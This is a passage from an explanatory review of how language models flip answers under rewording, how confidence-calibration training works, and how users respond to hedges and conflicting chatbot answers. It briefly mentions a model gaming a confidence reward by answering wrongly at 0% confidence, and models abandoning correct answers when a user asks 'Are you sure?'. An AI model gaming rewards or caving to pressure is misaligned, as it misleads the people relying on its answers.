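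This test has a weakness. The researchers built the steering direction from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction already included the tendency to abstain. Steering with it would probably have changed the abstention rate even if the direction contained no information about whether the answer was right.

Another result comes close to question-level tracking. When the second prompt added the option to abstain, GPT-4o's preferred answer among the original four stayed the same on 82% of questions. Its probabilities for those four answers shifted more on questions where it abstained than on those it answered. However, the second prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, so it was more than a rewording.

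Whether Gemma abstained when instructed to depended on how the instruction was worded. When told to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it rarely did so, even at high thresholds. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. A model may have a usable estimate of its uncertainty but act on it only under some wordings.

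### Making honest confidence the best policy

Training can target stated confidence directly, but the penalty has to reward honesty. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and states confidence c. If the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome, as in the Brier score, the expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c²

The table compares this with a penalty equal to the plain distance.

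| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squared penalty is lowest at the honest 70%, while the plain penalty is lowest at a stated confidence of 100%. Statisticians call a penalty a proper scoring rule if reporting confidence honestly minimises it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the squared penalty to a model that writes its confidence as a token. If qᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

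penalty = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

In the example, a model that writes "50" half the time and "90" the other half has an expected penalty of 0.25. Its best policy is to write "70" every time.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires several steps of reasoning. These are the averages over HotpotQA and four datasets that were not used in training:

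| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Training also improved Llama's calibration when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty in ordinary language, and ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.148. The benefit therefore carried over to new questions and new forms of confidence, but the main experiments did not include reworded questions.

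### Rewarding confidence and correctness together

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues (2026), introduced a reward that scores both the answer and the stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give it as

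reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the first z, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An answer with probability p of being right, given with honest confidence, earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average.

On the bridge question, if 1912 has a 70% chance of being right and 1913 has a 30% chance, answering 1912 with 70% confidence earns an average reward of 0.49, while answering 1913 with 30% confidence earns 0.09. The best policy is therefore to answer 1912 every time with 70% confidence, as a coherent model would. In principle, this reward could reduce flips as well as overconfidence.

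Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, which they trained on mathematics problems. They evaluated the model on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight non-mathematics benchmarks. CalibSFT, in the last row, is an extra training stage they added before reinforcement learning.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
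| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Correctness and confidence | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and confidence | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Rewarding confidence helped, but the model's ratings stayed bunched at a few high values. Before training, fewer than 5% of its replies had confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only values the model states, so those it almost never states barely affect the training. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

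CalibSFT first trains the model to use the whole confidence scale. It takes 50 answers to each question and sets each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 35 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.70, so right answers get a target of 0.85 and wrong ones get 0.35. The training uses equal numbers of replies for each target value so that high values do not dominate.

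These targets encourage a model to match its confidence to the answer it gives, because different answers to the same question can have different confidence targets. But the main tests again used held-out questions in their original wording.

### Training on agreement between answers

Other methods train a model to report how consistent its answers are, whether or not they are right. For Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They gave each answer a hedge, from "impossible" to "certain", based on the share of the other nine answers that did not contradict it. Another model rewrote each answer to include its hedge, and they trained the original model on the results.

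On PopQA, this raised the three models' scores on cMFG, which measures how well hedging matches consistency, to between 0.71 and 0.79. Prompting alone reached at most 0.59. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did almost as well on two datasets not used in training. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The main experiments did not reword any questions.

The best scores are only slightly above the 0.75 that a model can get by always sounding 50% sure, although the trained models did vary their hedges. The largest model hedged with "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA replies, such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A reader would probably take this as a denial that Michell directed the film, not as a weakly held answer that he did.

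Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, which also rewards a model for judging its own performance. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence, and the main reward depends on how well these numbers match the consistency of its sampled answers. The model also predicts how many of its sentences will have well-matched confidence. If F is the actual share and F̂ the prediction, then

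Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

When a reply matches consistency better than the average reply to the same question, training multiplies its advantage on this measure by 1 + Z. If the advantage is 0.2 and the actual share is 0.8, a correct prediction doubles the advantage to 0.4, while a prediction of 0.3 raises it to 0.35.

The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested ten tasks, using cMFG*, their revised version of the score.

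| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The self-assessment made a large difference for Qwen and a smaller one for Llama. Both models improved on tasks very different from PopQA, including mathematics. The main tests covered new questions and subjects, but not new wordings of the same questions.

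### A preregistered failure

Cacioli tried to give Gemma 3 4B similar information through ordinary training examples, after publicly registering the method and the criteria for success. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers.

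After this training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Keeping only those questions had removed most of the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to state 95% confidence almost every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, but accuracy was still only 49.7%. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to its question. On MMLU, which was not used in training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

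The trained model almost always stated its confidence as either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated at 95% and 22.3% of those it rated at 5%. Its stated confidence is therefore a useful warning, but not an accurate probability. The study used one small model and one training run, and it did not test reworded questions.

Cacioli describes the method as compressing ten samples into one reply, and estimates that this loses about 22.5% of their information. But the ten-sample score, which has an AUROC of 0.999, counts how many answers were correct, so it requires an answer key. Agreement between answers, which a user could observe, might not perform as well.

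### Why agreement on one wording may not be enough

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and metacognitive feedback both measure consistency by repeating a question in the same words, which can miss flips between wordings. How much they miss depends on where the disagreement comes from. Let pₓ be the share of answers to wording x that are 1912, and let p̄ be the average share over all wordings. If every other answer is 1913, then

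p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₓ(1 − pₓ) + variance of pₓ

The left side measures total disagreement. The first term on the right is disagreement within each wording, and the second is disagreement between wordings. Two models that both answer 1912 in 70% of their replies can differ completely:

| Model's answers | Total | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording gives 1912 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
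| Seven wordings always give 1912, three always give 1913 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Training the first model on any one wording would teach it roughly the right level of doubt. The second model would learn to state 1912 with certainty under seven wordings and 1913 with certainty under the other three.

Most models probably fall between these extremes, and the training studies did not measure how much of the disagreement came from each source. If most answer changes happen because the model is split almost evenly between answers, and that split also shows up when the same question is repeated, training on one wording should help considerably.

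Training on correctness is less prone to this problem. If 1912 is right, ConfTuner and the combined reward penalise high confidence in 1913 even when the model gives that answer every time. But these methods require an answer key, which doesn't exist for many moral questions. They also can't work unless the model's activations differ in some way between the wrong answer and right answers that it gives just as consistently.

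Agreement training could cover rewording with a small change to the data. Researchers could draw one answer to each of ten wordings, instead of ten answers to one wording, and use each answer's share of the total as its target confidence. On the bridge question, 1912 would get a target of 70% and 1913 a target of 30%, whichever wording the model received.

The model would then have to learn to express doubt about 1913 under a wording that always leads it to that answer. Before training, researchers could check whether this is feasible by fitting a probe to the activations from a single wording and testing whether the probe predicts the majority share across all ten wordings.

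## Studies of how users are affected

A user who reads one confident reply has no cue to ask again, so two people who word the same problem differently can act on opposite advice without knowing it. The studies below examine what people tell a chatbot, how they judge its certainty, and what they do when they see a hedge or a contradiction. None covers the whole sequence from a reworded question to the model's stated confidence to the user's decision.

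### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from hay fever to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know that answer, had listed the relevant conditions.

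Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario with no participant involved, and checked how often the models mentioned a relevant condition while talking to participants.

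| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Alone, chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition about a third of the time (less than 34.5%). The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies a success rate a little under half. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

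Participants' answers therefore omitted much of the models' knowledge, and the table shows that some of it never came up in the conversation. Participants also had trouble recognising the relevant conditions that did come up. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than the share among the chatbots' unsorted suggestions.

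### Wording or missing symptoms?

Participants often left out necessary information, so these failures are not mainly evidence about rewording. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of this information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains but left out details such as their location and frequency. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

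A message with fewer symptoms is a different question, so a model that answers it differently has not flipped in the sense used here. CNA Lifestyle reports that user error seemed to explain about half of the mistakes. Bean and colleagues found incomplete first messages in a similar proportion of the conversations they sampled, 16 of 30, but their sample was not limited to failures.

Two participants with the scenario about bleeding around the brain sent very similar messages, which come much closer to a rewording. Both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received chatbot advice to lie down in a dark room, the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and neither saw the other's reply.

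Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case. A single pair of messages can't show whether the wording caused the difference in advice, which could also have come from random sampling or from a small detail in one message that matters to a doctor. Researchers could have doctors select messages that describe the same symptoms, then send each one to the model many times. If the advice varied more between messages than between repeats of the same message, the wording would be responsible.

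The trial did not measure the chatbots' stated confidence, but that confidence may have mattered to some participants. When asked to justify their choices, two participants seemed to treat the chatbot as if it were human, making remarks such as "the AI seemed pretty confident".

If developers have a language model play the patient instead of recruiting people, the simulated patients may describe the same symptoms too similarly to reveal how much the advice depends on the description. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated patients for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Real participants varied much more.

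### Would newer models do better?

The trial took place between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had since phased out the model in the study, and that newer models were significantly better at answering health questions. According to OpenAI's internal data, current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

Follow-up questions from the chatbot could help a user who leaves out a symptom, which was a common problem in the trial. They would help less when two users give the same facts in different words, unless the questions lead both conversations to the same conclusion. Bean also argues that the chatbot may be responsible for asking about relevant symptoms, rather than relying on the user to know which ones to mention.

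*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The models were right 63.6% of the time when the prompt looked like an exam question and 70.1% when it looked like a patient's message. The general instructions to the model also differed between the two versions, so the format alone may not explain the difference.

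This result is mildly encouraging for ordinary users, because writing like a patient did not make the advice worse. But the models answered prepared prompts, and the Oxford trial found its largest losses when people were involved. Better answers to these prompts do not show that the newer models would have helped the trial's participants more.

### What people infer from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from a model's reply whether its answer is reliable. Across two experiments, 301 people in the US each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could not see the model's token-level confidence.

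In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table gives the AUROC of the models' token-level confidence and of the participants' estimates.

| Model and questions | Token-level confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, academic multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, academic multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

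The models' probabilities helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but people reading the explanations did only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had chosen questions to span a wide range of token-level confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People may overestimate a model less on easier everyday questions, though they could still have difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones.

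In the second experiment, 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with no explanation.

A chatbot can answer 1912 to one wording of a question and 1913 to another, and give equally long and fluent explanations for both. This is a problem for anyone who decides whether to ask again based on a reply's overall impression. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

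### Do hedges help?

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were least confident in replies that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those with "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings for replies in which this wording matched the model's token-level confidence. For these replies, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right from wrong answers than with the default explanations.

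This was a simulation based on selected ratings, since no participant saw a full set of matched replies. More importantly, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could learn from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they had only their own knowledge to replace it with. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

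The results were better when people could look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes/no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. In two of these groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

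| Group | People | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. However, no group that used the AI did better than the group without it, partly because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a good chatbot would be on most questions.

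The researchers conclude that first-person hedges work better, but their other comparisons make this less clear. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, agreement was 13.8 percentage points lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones. In the first-person group, the difference was 6.1 points and could have been due to chance.

An exploratory analysis suggests this is because reading "I'm not sure" on some answers made people more careful with all of them. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. Being more careful overall helped in this experiment, but it is different from using a hedge to tell which answers are unreliable.

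The AI's hedges were also unrelated to whether it was right. People who saw a first-person hedge on a correct answer were slightly less likely to answer correctly themselves (89.2%, compared with 92.2% without the hedge). With an impersonal hedge, the drop was larger, from 94.8% to 83.1%. People's accuracy might not have fallen if the AI had hedged only its unreliable answers.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. This gives some support to the objection, which Yona and colleagues discuss, that users prefer confident answers. A company that judges its chatbot by how many people return could therefore have a reason to remove hedges that make its users more accurate.

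### When people see answers that disagree

The most direct way to reveal a changed answer is to show the user both answers. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Passages with the same answer were paraphrases of each other. Participants first gave their own answer, then read the passages and answered questions about them.

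People who saw conflicting passages considered the AI less capable. They also scored higher on comprehension after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct. This gain appeared with two passages but not with three. One participant said that the differences forced them to stop and consider the information in each passage.

The results also show how participants can be affected when every answer contains the same mistake. The table covers those who had correctly answered "United Kingdom" before reading anything.

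| Passages they read | Changed to "Germany" |
|---|---|
| One, wrong | 3 of 3 |
| Two, both wrong | 7 of 7 |
| Three, all wrong | 8 of 9 |
| Three, two of them wrong | 11 of 16 |

When all the passages were wrong, 18 of 19 people changed a correct answer. When one of the three passages was correct, 11 of 16 did. The numbers are small and come from a single question. They also don't show that several agreeing passages persuade people more than one does, because all three people who read a single wrong passage changed their answer.

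People who notice a contradiction still have to decide which answer to believe. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, although fluency is a poor guide for the reasons given above. Others chose the passage that matched what they already believed. One participant felt confident in "Germany" because two of the three passages agreed on it.

People can also notice contradictions without being shown them side by side. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant said they trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. In a larger experiment, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately,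 so something else about those three explanations may have contributed.

### What developers promise and what products show

Two developers have published documents that describe how their models should express uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, asks the model to be open about its confidence and to sound neither more nor less sure than it is. The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, and the new version lists honesty and transparency together as one of its five values.

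A model can't apply OpenAI's 2024 ranking directly, because it can only estimate the odds that its answer is right when it decides whether to hedge. Anthropic's standard is easier to apply within a single conversation, but it doesn't rule out a flip, since the bridge model could be reporting its confidence honestly both times.

Steyvers and colleagues point out that chat products rarely show users a measure of confidence. Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity often link to sources, which let a user check an answer but don't indicate how likely it is to change.

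Lee and colleagues suggest that products should reveal inconsistencies to users. A chatbot could ask the model a user's question in two wordings and show both answers when they conflict. This would roughly double the computation, but users would see the conflict without having to suspect a problem first. Their experiment gives some reason to show two answers rather than three.

### Asking again in a fresh conversation

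Until products do this, users can reword a question themselves. Asking the reworded question in a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off, keeps the first answer from influencing the second. Replying "Are you sure?" is not a substitute, because models often abandon correct answers when a user expresses doubt.

A user who asks a question in two wordings and gets conflicting answers knows not to rely on either, but learns much less if the answers agree. Suppose a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions correctly however the user words them, and for each of another 20 it gives the same wrong answer in every wording. On the remaining 20, each wording is equally likely to produce the right answer or one particular wrong answer.

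| Wordings tried | Questions where all answers agree | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70% |
| 2 | 90 | 72% |
| 3 | 85 | 74% |
| 10 | 80 | 75% |

In this invented example, a user who tries two wordings would see a contradiction on ten of the 20 unstable questions. When the two answers agree, the chance that they are right rises only from 70% to 72%. Even ten wordings can't raise it above about 75%, because the chatbot repeats its stable errors every time. Agreement would be more informative for a model with fewer stable errors, but the experiments described earlier did find such errors, including some that no paraphrase corrected. A user who feels more certain after two matching answers may therefore be worse off than one who asked once and remained cautious.

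When the answers conflict, the user should check a source other than the chatbot instead of choosing the reply that sounds better. In an emergency, the user should also consider how much harm each possible mistake could do. If the chatbot recommends going to hospital in one reply and resting in another, wrongly resting is more dangerous than making an unnecessary trip to hospital.

### Asking neutrally and giving the full facts

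Stating an opinion first can make a model more likely to agree with it, so it makes sense to ask a neutral question. Closed questions may cause a related problem. Several participants in the Oxford trial asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the answers the chatbot could give. A more open question would be "What could be causing this?", followed by all the symptoms, when they began and how severe they are.

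The experiments with factual questions showed that neutral wording does not make answers stable. For medical questions, complete information probably matters more than perfect phrasing, since missing symptoms were a much more common problem in the 30 conversations than similar messages getting opposite advice.

### Checking sources

There is better evidence that sources help users, provided that people read them. In the 308-person experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, participants relied more on correct answers and less on wrong ones when given clickable sources, but not when given explanations.

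*How Google's "Near-Accurate" AI Overviews Fuels Misinformation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a study of the AI answers that Google shows above its search results. More than half of the answers rated correct linked to sources that did not fully support them. If this is typical, a user who follows a link will often have to look elsewhere to confirm the answer, even when it is right.

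People also open sources less often than they report. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, participants clicked at least one link for roughly a third of the AI's answers, but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have read only the titles. One participant assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title seemed to give the same answer.

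How long checking takes depends on the task. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine, and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. In the medical experiment, people without the AI were faster and more accurate, averaging 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for people who saw its unhedged answers.

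Spending a minute checking a chatbot's answer is usually worthwhile for a medical, legal or financial decision, though it may not be for a trivial question. A reliable independent source can reveal an error that the chatbot repeats however the question is worded.
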